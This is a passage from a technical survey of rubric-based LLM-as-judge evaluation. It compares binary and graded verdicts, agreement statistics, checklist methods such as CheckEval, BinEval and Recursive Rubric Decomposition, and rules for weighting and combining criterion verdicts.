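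Agreement between judges and people, measured by macro F1, ranged from 0.527 to 0.567 with three grading levels and from 0.717 to 0.760 with two. Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to distinguish between reports.

However, the researchers produced the binary verdicts by counting every "partially satisfied" in the three-level verdicts as "not satisfied", rather than by asking yes-or-no questions. The comparison therefore shows how agreement changes when two levels are merged, but it can't show whether a judge is more accurate when it has to choose between yes and no.

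Merging the verdicts into two levels makes grading stricter about merits but more lenient about faults. Some criteria describe errors and carry negative weights, so a report that partly commits an error receives half the penalty with three levels and none with two.

Merging did not change the order of the systems:

| System | Three levels | Two levels |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 0.677 | 0.615 |
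| OpenAI Deep Research | 0.664 | 0.597 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 0.566 | 0.487 |

This is weak evidence that the middle level is useless, because Perplexity was far behind and only the order of the first two was in doubt. The middle level also wasn't rare. A partly met criterion earns half its points, so a fall of 0.062 to 0.079 means at least 12% to 16% of the available points belonged to criteria the judge called partly met.

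### Why fewer levels raise agreement

Part of the gain from using two levels instead of three comes from chance, because two raters who choose at random agree half the time with two options and a third of the time with three. Macro F1 has the same baselines if all labels are equally common. Averaged over the three judges and three systems, macro F1 was 0.730 on two levels and 0.545 on three. Rescaling both so that guessing scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1 gives 0.461 and 0.318, which reduces the gap from 0.185 to 0.143. This correction is rough because the labels were probably not equally common.

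Merging also removes the boundary that raters find hardest. In this invented example, a person and a judge each assess 100 criteria:

| Person's verdict | Judge: met | Judge: partly met | Judge: not met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met | 40 | 8 | 2 |
| Partly met | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Not met | 2 | 8 | 20 |

Two raters agree on 68 criteria. On another 14, one says "partly met" and the other says "not met". Counting both as "not met" raises agreement to 82, although neither rater has changed a verdict.

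| Measure | Three levels | Two levels |
|---|---|---|
| Share of verdicts that agree | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| Macro F1 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Weighted kappa (quadratic) | 0.70 | 0.64 |

The first two measures do not correct for chance. Cohen's kappa does, but it still rises because the merged disagreements were real, not due to chance. Weighted kappa counts a two-level disagreement four times as heavily as a one-level disagreement, and it shows better agreement for the three-level verdicts. The same set of verdicts can therefore support either scale, depending on the statistic.

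A fairer experiment would ask some judges for a yes or no and others for three levels, merge the three levels into yes or no afterwards, and compare both sets of verdicts with the same yes-or-no labels from people. Both sets would then have the same baseline and boundary.

Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha correct for chance agreement among more than two raters. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, show that the two are almost identical on yes-or-no verdicts. They also show that the Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlations equal one another on such verdicts, so reporting all three provides no more evidence than reporting one. Cohen's kappa equals this shared value if the judge gives yes verdicts as often as people do, and is closer to zero otherwise.

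Correcting for chance can also mislead, because kappa can be low even when raters agree on most verdicts. This problem, known as the kappa paradox, matters for checklists full of easy criteria. Suppose a person and a judge each say yes to 95 of 100 criteria but choose different criteria for their five noes. They agree on 90%, yet kappa is −0.05, because two raters who say yes that often would agree on 90.5% by chance. Rao and Callison-Burch therefore advise publishing the full table of verdicts, which also shows whether a judge is too strict or too lenient.

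Besides giving a yes-or-no verdict or a graded score, a judge may answer "cannot assess". Researchers drop these answers, count them as noes or treat them as a separate category. Each choice changes what is being measured, and a judge can look more accurate when researchers exclude the cases it declined to decide.

### CheckEval

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *CheckEval*, did put yes-or-no questions to judges. Their method turns a broad quality such as fluency into a checklist in four steps:

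1. People divide the quality into components. For the fluency of a summary, these include grammar, formatting, completeness and readability.
2. They write a few seed questions, such as "Are all words in the sentence spelled correctly?"
3. GPT-4o expands the seeds in two ways. Elaboration makes a question more specific, for example by asking about the spelling of proper nouns. Diversification adds a related question, such as whether all sentences are complete.
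4. GPT-4o removes questions that repeat others, that belong to a different quality, or for which "yes" would not mean better text.

The score is the share of questions answered yes. Judges answer related questions together in one prompt because a pilot found no noticeable difference from asking them one at a time.

Lee, Kim and colleagues tested twelve judges of the GPT-4o generation on three collections. SummEval has 1,600 summaries, which people scored from 1 to 5 on four qualities. Topical-Chat has about 360 replies in conversations, and QAGS tests whether summaries are factually consistent with their sources. The main baseline was G-Eval, which asks for one score per quality. The table gives Spearman correlations with human scores, which compare how the two rank the texts, for G-Eval and then CheckEval:

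| Judge | SummEval | Topical-Chat | QAGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of twelve | 0.40 / 0.48 | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.46 / 0.57 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.52 / 0.55 | 0.64 / 0.65 | 0.60 / 0.66 |
| GPT-4o | 0.32 / 0.50 | 0.52 / 0.64 | 0.18 / 0.59 |

The checklist helped most where a judge had used the graded scale badly. Mistral-Large, which was already good at it, gained little.

Asking more questions can help even when the number of levels stays the same, but it doesn't always. Two parts of the data help to separate these effects, because G-Eval's scale there was already 0 or 1. On QAGS, asking many binary questions instead of one raised the average correlation by 0.11. On groundedness, the Topical-Chat quality that concerns a reply's use of background facts, 26 questions did no better than one (0.49 for both).

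A longer checklist also adds less than the number of possible total scores suggests. The seed questions alone number about four per quality, and the final checklists have 20 to 35 questions. The additional questions raised the average correlation from 0.46 to 0.48 on SummEval and from 0.53 to 0.55 on Topical-Chat. A likely reason is that some questions do little to distinguish between replies. In one published example, the checklist for whether a reply sounds natural asks if it avoids jargon and major grammatical errors, and most replies from a modern language model would pass both.

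### Agreement between CheckEval's judges

The paper's main claim is about reliability. Its abstract reports that CheckEval raises average agreement between judges by 0.45, but some of the baseline figures behind such comparisons look wrong. When the researchers cut G-Eval's scores down to two levels, the three large judges had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.01 on Topical-Chat and a Fleiss' kappa of 0.57. On binary verdicts these two measures should nearly coincide. The kappa figures are more plausible and show a smaller gain:

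| Fleiss' kappa between judges | G-Eval | G-Eval cut to two levels | CheckEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval, all twelve | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| SummEval, three large judges | 0.16 | 0.46 | 0.67 |
| Topical-Chat, all twelve | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Topical-Chat, three large judges | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.67 |

Lee, Kim and colleagues correctly conclude from the middle column that the output format doesn't explain the whole improvement. But merging levels closed between a third and three fifths of the gap without changing what the judges were asked.

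The remaining gap is hard to interpret because CheckEval's figures appear to measure agreement on individual questions, while G-Eval's measure agreement on scores for whole texts. Pooling questions about criteria that are easy and hard to meet raises kappa. If every judge answers yes to "Is the text in English?" and no to "Is every sentence memorable?" for all summaries, kappa is 1, even though the judges have not distinguished between the summaries.

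The results for relevance illustrate the difference between reliability and validity. The twelve judges agreed with each other more on relevance than on the other three SummEval qualities, with a kappa of 0.76, but nine of them matched human scores less well with the checklist than with G-Eval's single score.

Human graders using the checklist don't reproduce the graded scores exactly either. Three people completed it for 20 summaries, and their totals correlated at 0.69 with the original 1-to-5 scores.

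### BinEval

*Ask, Don't Judge* (Cho, Chawla and colleagues, 2026) introduced BinEval, which writes the questions automatically. According to *Decomposing LLM Judge Scores Into Yes/No Questions*, a NotesByLex blog post about the paper, a model first condenses the task's instructions into a list of explicit requirements, then breaks each requirement into yes-or-no questions. The prompt for this is the same for every task, so nobody has to write seeds. The judge answers each question independently, and the score for a quality is again the share of yeses.

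With Claude as judge, BinEval's scores had an average Spearman correlation of 0.563 with human scores on SummEval. On QAGS, the average Pearson correlation was 0.604, with 0.665 on summaries of CNN articles and 0.543 on the very short XSum summaries, according to Cho and colleagues. CheckEval's best judge scored 0.549 on SummEval and 0.668 on QAGS. Because the judges differ, these figures don't show which way of writing questions is better, but automatically generated questions at least seem to work about as well as questions based on human seeds.

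Cho and colleagues also report that BinEval's scores follow the distribution of human scores more closely than earlier judges' scores, which bunch near the top. Adding up many verdicts should help with this, because the total can fall between "good" and "perfect".

The weakness is relevance, as with CheckEval. G-Eval with GPT-4 matched human relevance scores better, and relevance was the only quality that did not improve when the researchers used failed questions to revise the prompts. NotesByLex suggests that a broad judgement of relevance is hard to divide into independent checks. A summary must select the most important points, and a question about one point can't easily show whether it mattered more than the points left out. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) also finds that checklists do not always improve grading.

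### Partial credit in a derivation

Suppose the task is to integrate $3x^2+1$ from 0 to 2. The antiderivative is $x^3+x$ and the answer is 10. One candidate finds the antiderivative but calculates $2^3$ as 6 and gets 8. Another forgets the $x$ in the antiderivative, calculates $2^3$ correctly and also gets 8. Both get a no on the criterion "derives the correct answer". Many teachers would give the first candidate more credit, because its only mistake is in arithmetic.

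The usual reply is to use finer criteria:

| Criterion | Arithmetic slip | Wrong antiderivative |
|---|---|---|
| Finds a correct antiderivative | Yes | No |
| Substitutes both limits into the antiderivative it found | Yes | Yes |
| Gives 10 as the answer | No | No |

The scores are now 0.67 and 0.33. The words "it found" matter because if the second criterion instead required the values in the reference solution, $8+2$, both candidates would fail it, and an answer with a single early mistake would lose marks at every later step. *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a financial benchmark that uses binary items modelled on those in ResearchRubrics, addresses a similar problem by penalizing each error only once.

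Grouping several checks into one criterion can also discard partial credit. In *LiveEvalBench* (2026), a benchmark for generated websites, a criterion may consist of several tasks, and a site that fails any of them gets no points for that criterion. A site that passes nine out of ten tasks then scores the same on that criterion as one that passes none. This makes sense if the feature is useful only when every part works, but otherwise each task should be its own criterion.

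### Degrees of clarity

Clarity doesn't divide into natural steps the way a derivation does. An explanation may be clear at the start and confusing by the end, so neither "yes" nor "no" accurately answers "Is the explanation clear?" Lee, Kim and colleagues expect this problem to grow as explanations get longer.

CheckEval gave uniformly low groundedness scores to Topical-Chat replies that people had rated poorly, and could hardly separate bad replies from very bad ones. G-Eval's scores matched the human ratings of these replies better. CheckEval did better on higher-rated texts. For the fluency of summaries that people rated 3 or higher, its scores had an average correlation of 0.34 with human ratings, compared with 0.16 for G-Eval.

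Finer criteria can also help a judge assess clarity. For example, the judge can check whether each section states its main point and whether the text defines technical terms at first use. *Prosa* (Malaquias Jr. et al., 2026) argues that such verdicts are simpler to obtain because each concerns only one criterion. But an answer can pass both checks and still be hard to follow. If the aim is to measure how easily a reader understands the text, a scale with a few well-described levels may be more valid than a list of yes-or-no proxies.

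### A threshold hidden in "adequately"

The criterion "adequately explains why $n^2+n$ is even" looks binary but requires a graded judgement. The judge has to decide how good the explanation is and then whether that is good enough. If $q$ is the quality of the explanation and $t_j$ is the standard that judge $j$ applies, the verdict is

$$v_j = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } q \ge t_j \\ 0 & \text{if } q < t_j. \end{cases}$$

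Suppose two judges assess quality identically on a scale from 0 to 1, but one accepts anything from 0.4 upwards and the other anything from 0.7 upwards. Their yes-or-no verdicts will differ on every answer between those thresholds, which is 30% of all answers if quality is evenly spread across the scale. Graded scores would show that the judges agree about quality and differ only in strictness.

This seems to happen in practice. In ResearchRubrics, judges and people disagreed somewhat more often on criteria about references and about combining information from several sources. Sharma and colleagues suggest that models struggle to decide what counts as an adequate citation or argument.

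One reply is to state the threshold in the criterion, as in "Gives a reason that covers every positive whole number, not just examples." Splitting the criterion into the steps of one particular proof would be more precise, but it would fail correct proofs that use other methods, as criteria copied from a reference do.

Examples also make a threshold clearer. Adding short examples to the ResearchRubrics criteria raised macro F1 on two levels by 1.2 to 2.8 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Having a language model expand the criteria with qualifiers and examples lowered it by 19 to 22 points, to between 0.508 and 0.564, not far above guessing. The annotators had used the original wording, so the expanded criteria may have required something different.

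### The probability of "yes" as a grade

Another way to recover the missing detail is to use the probability that the judge assigns to "yes". UniEval does this, as NotesByLex's *UniEval* explains, and so did Huynh and colleagues when they compared separate and joint calls. With probabilities $p_i$ for $n$ criteria, the score is their average,

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i.$$

When the score is based on the judge's probability of answering yes, two explanations that both get a yes can receive different scores if one has a probability of 0.55 and the other 0.95. The judge still answers a simple question, and the designer doesn't have to define any levels.

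But this probability measures the judge's confidence, not the answer's quality. A judge can be almost certain that a mediocre explanation barely meets a clear threshold, and unsure about an excellent one because the criterion is ambiguous. The skew towards "yes" in Huynh and colleagues' joint calls also makes it hard to tell answers apart.

Using the probability of a "yes" verdict as a score works poorly with reasoning judges. Such a judge has usually reached its conclusion before it writes the verdict, so the probability will tend to be close to 0 or 1. Running the judge several times and taking the share of yeses avoids this, but takes several times as much compute. For a matter of degree such as clarity, asking the judge once to choose one of four described levels takes less compute and measures the quality more directly.

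## Turning many verdicts into one score

Once a judge has answered yes or no on each criterion, the designer has to choose a rule for combining the answers into one score. Different rules can change which candidate scores higher, even when the verdicts are identical.

Adding a second answer to the Thirteenth Amendment question illustrates this. Answer A is the one from earlier, which gives the House vote and the ratification date and makes the false claim about 36 states. Answer B gives both votes in Congress correctly and adds that Georgia's vote completed ratification later in 1865, but omits the exact date. The last two columns show choices a designer might make.

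| Criterion | Answer A | Answer B | Points | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the date of the Senate vote | No | Yes | +2 | Good to have |
| Gives the date of the House vote | Yes | Yes | +2 | Good to have |
| Gives the date of ratification | Yes | No | +6 | Mandatory |
| Names Georgia as the deciding state | No | Yes | +1 | Ideal |
| Falsely says that all 36 states had ratified | Yes | No | −2 | Good to have (avoiding it) |

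Three common rules, each explained below, give these scores:

| Rule | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of criteria met | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Points with a penalty | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Mandatory criterion | 0.52 | 0 |

B scores much higher than A when every criterion counts the same, but A scores higher under the other two rules. Doubling the penalty for the false claim would lower A's points score to 0.36, below B's.

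### The share of criteria met

The simplest rule counts the yeses. Qin, Song and colleagues (2024), in *InFoBench*, call their version the Decomposed Requirements Following Ratio. If $r_{ij}$ is 1 when the answer to instruction $i$ meets requirement $j$ and 0 when it does not, and $m_i$ is the number of requirements in that instruction, then

$$\text{DRFR} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} r_{ij}}{\sum_i m_i}.$$

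Small deviations count as failures. If the user asks for ten one-sentence hotel reviews and one has two sentences, the answer gets a no on that requirement.

The formula pools all requirements, so instructions with more requirements count for more. InFoBench has 252 easy instructions and 248 hard ones, but the hard ones contain 69% of the requirements. This helped Claude 2.1, which met 82.9% of the easy requirements and 87.9% of the hard ones. Its pooled score of 86.4% put it third of six models. Weighting the two sets by their number of instructions would give it about 85.4% and drop it to fifth, behind Gemini Pro and Llama 2.

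### Points and penalties

HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark, assigns each criterion between −10 and 10 points. A yes on a criterion with negative points means that the answer did something wrong. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes the calculation. With $z_{ij}$ as the verdict and $w_{ij}$ as the points, the score for conversation $i$ is

$$S_i = \frac{\sum_j w_{ij} z_{ij}}{\sum_{j:\,w_{ij}>0} w_{ij}}.$$

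Each conversation then counts equally in the average, however many criteria it has. The median conversation has 11 criteria, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which compares the design of its Chinese medical benchmark with HealthBench's.

*OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a clinician whose haemophilia patient keeps bleeding after treatment. An answer earns 10 points for calling for emergency help in its first two sentences, 7 for mentioning fluids and 8 for giving a specific dose of clotting factor. It loses 10 if it never directs the user to emergency help. The graded answer mentioned fluids but earned no other points and never directed the user to emergency help, so it scored −3 out of a possible 25, or −0.12.

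This answer lost 20 points for one omission, because it missed the reward and also incurred the penalty. The two criteria together distinguish three cases, so this is not just double counting. If the rest of the answer stayed the same, it would score 0.68 if it called for help at once, 0.28 if it did so at the end and −0.12 if it never did.

Negative scores can also be handled in different ways. Ravichandran and colleagues' pseudocode raises any negative answer score to 0 before averaging, whereas *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* limits only the final average to between 0 and 100%. A model that scores −0.4 on one conversation and 0.6 on another gets 0.30 under the first rule and 0.10 under the second. The difference matters most on HealthBench's hard subset, where low scores are common. Ravichandran and colleagues, who work for the company behind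 the medical assistant DR. INFO, report that it scores 0.68 on this subset, compared with a published 0.46 for GPT-5. If the two figures were calculated under different rules, that may explain part of the gap.

Another option is to rewrite each penalty as a criterion that an answer meets by avoiding the mistake. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this and gives the rewritten criterion the same number of points, now positive. If $T$ is an answer's total under the HealthBench rule, $P$ the sum of the positive points and $N$ the summed size of all possible penalties, the score changes from $T/P$ to $(T+N)/(P+N)$. Answers to the same question keep their order, but averaging over many questions can still change how models rank, because $N$ varies from question to question.

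### Mandatory criteria

Under a points rule, an answer can make up for a serious failure with enough minor successes. Maloo (2026), in *KWBench*, prevents this with a gate. The benchmark has 223 professional tasks in which the obvious reading of the situation is wrong, and each task has five mandatory, five good-to-have and five ideal criteria. With $\bar g$ and $\bar i$ as the shares of good-to-have and ideal criteria met,

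$$S = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the answer fails any mandatory criterion} \\ 0.40 + 0.35\,\bar g + 0.25\,\bar i & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

One task asks for an improvement plan for an engineer who has sued an employer. Maloo argues that a single goal based on colleagues' feedback would compromise the whole plan, because the engineer could blame the colleagues in court. Partial credit for the other goals would therefore overstate the plan's value.

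The gate changes the results greatly. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of 16 models, passed it on only 27.9% of tasks. On the tasks where it scored zero, it still met about 60% of the good-to-have criteria, which a points rule would have credited.

A designer who thinks it too harsh to give an answer zero for a serious failure can report such failures separately. *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026) does this so that averaging doesn't hide disqualifying errors.

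### Letting the judge weigh its own verdicts

The judge can also choose the overall verdict after scoring the criteria. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, tested whether such verdicts follow from the scores. They used Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user questions. In a single reply for each question, a judge compared two answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, considered how much each criterion should matter, and gave an overall verdict.

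The researchers fitted a regression that predicts the overall verdict $o$ from the five criterion scores $f_1$ to $f_5$:

$$o = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{5} \beta_j f_j + \varepsilon.$$

They also tried a version with squares and products of the scores. The table shows how much of the variation in overall verdicts neither version explained.

| Judge | Unexplained variance |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
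| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

Some of this variation may be legitimate, because the prompt lets the judge change the weights from one question to the next, and a regression with fixed weights can't capture such changes. The software also recorded "no preference" whenever it could not read a verdict.

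However, changing the weights would matter little if the five scores were nearly the same, and Feuer and colleagues found correlations above 0.93 between most pairs of criteria. If these correlations hold within individual questions, most of the unexplained variation must come from something other than the weights. Scoring the criteria one at a time changed the scores considerably but left the models in the same order.

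Converting the verdicts into Elo-style ratings, which estimate each model's strength from its wins and losses, raised the explained share to almost 100%. Feuer and colleagues argue that the conversion hides uncertainty. Some of the increase may come from averaging, since each rating combines hundreds of verdicts and their random errors partly cancel.

### Dawes's case for equal weights

If a formula does the combining, somebody has to choose the weights. The psychologist Robyn Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, argued that equal weights often do surprisingly well. Dawes compared expert predictions with two kinds of weighted sum, one with equal weights and one with weights fitted by regression. These are the correlations with the actual outcomes:

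| Prediction | Human judges | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judged in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.97 | Not reported |

Equal weights beat the judges every time. Fitted weights beat equal weights only for the psychiatric diagnoses, which had 861 patients and 11 predictors. Dawes says fitting needs at least 15 to 20 cases per predictor to beat equal weights. HealthBench has new criteria for each conversation, so fitting weights for a typical list of 11 criteria would take 165 to 220 human-graded answers to that one conversation.

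Dawes's explanation is that experts are good at deciding what to look for but bad at combining what they find. In one study, doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated overall severity. The ratings did not predict survival, but a regression on the coded features did. This supports using a formula instead of the judge's overall impression, though the evidence is about people, not language models.

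The exact weights often matter little. If $X$ and $Y$ are uncorrelated and have equal variance, $X+2Y$ and $2X+Y$ have a correlation of 0.80, although one doubles the weight of $Y$ and the other that of $X$. The argument has conditions, and rubrics can break all of them:

- The designer must know which direction is better for each variable, and that direction must not depend on the others. A specific dose improves medical advice about the right drug but makes advice about the wrong drug more dangerous.
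- The variables must be on comparable scales. Dawes standardises them first. Yes-or-no verdicts share a range but not a variance, so a criterion that 95% of answers meet has little influence on the ranking.
- The variables must not be negatively correlated. Completeness and conciseness often conflict. If $X$ and $Y$ have a correlation of −0.8, the correlation between the two sums above falls from 0.80 to zero.

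Differences in scale between criteria are a particular problem when the judge's probability of "yes" replaces its verdict, as *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out. Suppose that meeting one criterion raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.9 and meeting another raises it only from 0.6 to 0.7. With equal weights, meeting the first raises an answer's score eight times as much as meeting the second.

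Recent results are mixed on whether unequal weights help. In the health-checkup study, switching to equal weights changed the measured gap between two systems only from 0.103 to 0.109, but the original weights differed by just 25%. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) sets weights by having a model compare the importance of every pair of criteria. It reports that these weights predict which answer people prefer up to 5.79% more accurately than equal weights do. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) adds that a judge can check a word limit more reliably than tone, which is another reason for unequal weights.

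### How wrong verdicts change the score

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of the criteria that answers truly meet and rejects 70% of those they do not. If the true share of criteria met is $\theta$, the judge will on average report

$$p = 0.9\,\theta + 0.3\,(1-\theta) = 0.3 + 0.6\,\theta.$$

A model with a true share of 0.5 scores 0.60, and one with a true share of 0.9 scores 0.84, so the judge's errors shrink the gap between them from 0.40 to 0.24. Adding more criteria or answers doesn't correct this, because the error is systematic.

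Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the same two rates to explain a correction from epidemiology. If $q_1$ is the share of true yeses that the judge accepts and $q_0$ the share of true noes that it rejects, then

$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

This turns 0.60 back into 0.5 and 0.84 back into 0.9. The two rates have to come from verdicts that people have also labelled. In one of their examples, about 200 labels are enough for a confidence interval narrower than 0.1, as long as the judge has graded a very large number of answers.

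The correction can mislead if the judge's error rates differ between two models, a problem that *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) examines. Suppose model A truly meets 70% of criteria and model B 65%, but B writes so confidently that the judge rejects only 60% of its failures. The judge's scores are 0.720 for A and 0.725 for B. Applying the same correction to both gives 0.700 and 0.708, so B is still wrongly ahead, by a slightly larger margin.

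Even an accurate judge will often get something wrong on a long list. If each verdict is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, the chance of getting all the verdicts right on a list of ten criteria is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured this directly in *From Structure to Validity* by editing good answers to break one known criterion. DeepSeek-V4-Flash identified that criterion and no other in only 27% of cases, and Llama 3.1 405B in 34%. By the same calculation, a judge with 89% accuracy per verdict would get all 11 verdicts right on a list of 11 criteria roughly 27% of the time.

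One wrong verdict out of ten moves an equally weighted score by only 0.1, but it can change a close comparison. On a sample of 50 InFoBench instructions, GPT-4 agreed with the experts on 89% of individual requirements. When Qin and colleagues used its verdicts to decide which of two models had followed an instruction better, or whether they had tied, the result matched the experts' in only 59% of comparisons. Nearly all the mistakes involved ties, and GPT-4 reversed the winner in just 3%.

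Gates are much more sensitive to judging errors. If a judge is 95% accurate on each criterion and its errors are independent, a perfect answer passes five mandatory criteria only 77% of the time and otherwise scores zero. Maloo argues that KWBench's gate is not a noisy filter, because the top eight models all average between 76.6% and 84.1% on the tasks they pass. But this narrow range doesn't rule out noise, because wrongly failing good answers would lower the pass rate without spreading out the scores of the answers that pass. KWBench uses a single judge, and Maloo acknowledges that it needs checking against others.

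### When averaging removes noise

Random errors partly cancel when a score averages many verdicts. How much they cancel depends on whether the errors tend to occur together. If $K$ verdicts have equally large errors and each pair of errors has a correlation of $r$, the variance of their mean, relative to that of one verdict, is

$$\frac{1 + (K-1)\,r}{K}.$$

| Number of verdicts | $r = 0$ | $r = 0.3$ |
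|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.34 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.31 |

If the verdicts' errors have a correlation of 0.3, averaging ten verdicts reduces noise about as much as averaging 2.7 independent ones, and adding more verdicts can't bring the variance of the average below 30% of a single verdict's. Errors can occur together because of a halo effect, because the judge misreads a passage that several criteria depend on, or because two criteria cover nearly the same thing.

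The correlations of 0.93 in Arena-Hard Auto shouldn't be used in this formula, because they are between scores and the formula needs correlations between errors. Scores may also correlate because a good answer really is more correct, more complete and better written. If the correlation came entirely from shared error, averaging five criteria would reduce the variance by only 6%.

### Recursive Rubric Decomposition

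*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, which researchers at Meta published in February 2026, tries to add useful criteria without adding redundant ones. The method, Recursive Rubric Decomposition (RRD), has three stages:

1. A language model drafts criteria from the question and eight sample answers, four by GPT-4o and four by Gemini 2.5 Pro.
2. If more than two sample answers meet a criterion, the model proposes two narrower ones. One filter removes criteria that favour answers by a weak model, Llama 3 8B, over those by GPT-4o. Another removes criteria that largely repeat existing ones. The process stops after 15 rejections.
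3. A formula gives less weight to criteria whose verdicts tend to move together.

The theory behind this treats each criterion as a weak vote on which of two answers is better. With $m$ equally useful criteria of average strength $\mu$, noise variance $\sigma^2$ and noise correlation $\rho$, the probability of choosing the wrong answer is at most

$$\exp\left(-\frac{m\,\mu^2}{2\sigma^2\,[1+(m-1)\rho]}\right).$$

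Adding criteria lowers this limit, but correlation between them weakens the benefit exactly as it does in the variance formula. The method needs the first filter because a criterion that favours the worse answer has a negative $\mu$.

The researchers use what they call whitened weights, $w \propto \Sigma^{-1/2}\mathbf{1}$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the criteria's scores and $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones. Suppose three criteria have equal variance, the first two have a correlation of 0.9 and the third is independent. Their weights are then proportional to 0.73, 0.73 and 1. The two near-duplicates together count for almost one and a half criteria, so whitening reduces double counting but doesn't eliminate it.

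The researchers tested RRD on 350 pairs of answers from JudgeBench, which covers knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, and on PPE, a collection of about 10,200 human preferences between chatbot answers. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which the judge picked the better answer.

| Criteria given to the judge | JudgeBench, GPT-4o | JudgeBench, Llama 405B | PPE, GPT-4o | PPE, Llama 405B |
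|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 57.4 | 67.1 | 66.9 |
| Drafted from the question alone | 42.9 | 41.5 | 55.2 | 56.7 |
| Drafted with sample answers | 66.8 | 56.0 | 64.7 | 65.9 |
| Split and filtered, equal weights | 70.0 | 61.1 | 71.2 | 68.2 |
| Split and filtered, weights chosen by a model | 72.4 | 63.5 | 72.6 | 69.7 |
| Split and filtered, whitened weights | 73.3 | 64.8 | 73.7 | 70.9 |

The judge was less accurate with criteria drafted from the question alone than with no criteria. Adding sample answers produced the largest gain in every column, between 9.2 and 23.9 points, but in three of the four columns accuracy was still just below the judge's level without criteria. Splitting and filtering together added another 2.3 to 6.5 points, and whitening added 2.5 to 3.7 points over equal weights. The researchers never tested splitting without filtering, so how much each contributes is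 unknown.

With equal weights, the gain from splitting and filtering also depends on when the process stops. GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench was 67.4% when it stopped after 10 rejections, 70.0% after 15 and 66.3% after 20. The last figure is slightly below the 66.8% for the unsplit criteria. Whitened weights kept accuracy between 71.4% and 73.3% at every setting tested, which suggests that they offset some of the redundancy that longer lists introduce.

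The source of the sample answers mattered more than either step. When GPT-4o wrote all of them, accuracy with equal weights fell from 70.0% to 57.4%, barely above the judge's accuracy without criteria. With samples from Gemini alone, it was 66.6%. One likely reason is that a stronger model's answers work as reference answers. The prompt forbids criteria that contain the answer, but some still do. For a riddle about how many apples are left today, one criterion is that the answer states there are 10. On questions like this, much of the benefit may come from giving the judge the solution.

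The filters also miss some problems. One user asked for a sales email as short as possible. The first draft of the criteria had seven items, including a limit of 100 words. The final list had 30, including requirements for case studies, statistics, an analogy and an explanation of the technical process. Two covered the same point about search rankings, and only one still required brevity. With equal weights, a long email could easily outscore a short one.

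Qian and colleagues later tested the weighting step with the criteria and verdicts held fixed. Whitened weights lowered accuracy by 1.00 point compared with model-chosen importance weights when DeepSeek-V4-Flash was the judge, and raised it by 0.27 points when Llama 3.1 405B was the judge. Whitening's advantage over model-chosen weights in the original study was only 0.9 to 1.3 points, and it did not carry over reliably.

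## Whether split scores match human graders better than one overall score

Some studies find that splitting a judgement brings scores closer to those of human graders, and others find the opposite. The methods they compare often differ in more than the splitting. A fair comparison has to hold four things fixed:

- The judge model. Otherwise a better model can look like a better method.
- The detail of the instructions. Criteria often tell the judge what a good answer contains, so the judge that gives one overall score should see the same list.
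- The computation. Ten separate calls give a judge ten chances to reason. The overall judge should have a similar budget, for instance by grading ten times and averaging.
- The human scores. People can grade by criteria or give one overall score, and each format may favour judges that use it, as the comparison of DeCE with an overall judge suggested. If one method uses human scores for tuning, the other should have them too.

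None of the studies below holds all four fixed.

### One rubric against split rubrics

Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, reach the most negative conclusion about splitting. Their report, which the research institute RAND published in April 2026, compares five methods:

- Single rubric. One call contains the question, the answer and the experts' scoring scale, and the judge returns one score.
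- List of items. The judge uses the same rubric but checks one required item per call and gives it 0 or 1. The score is the sum.
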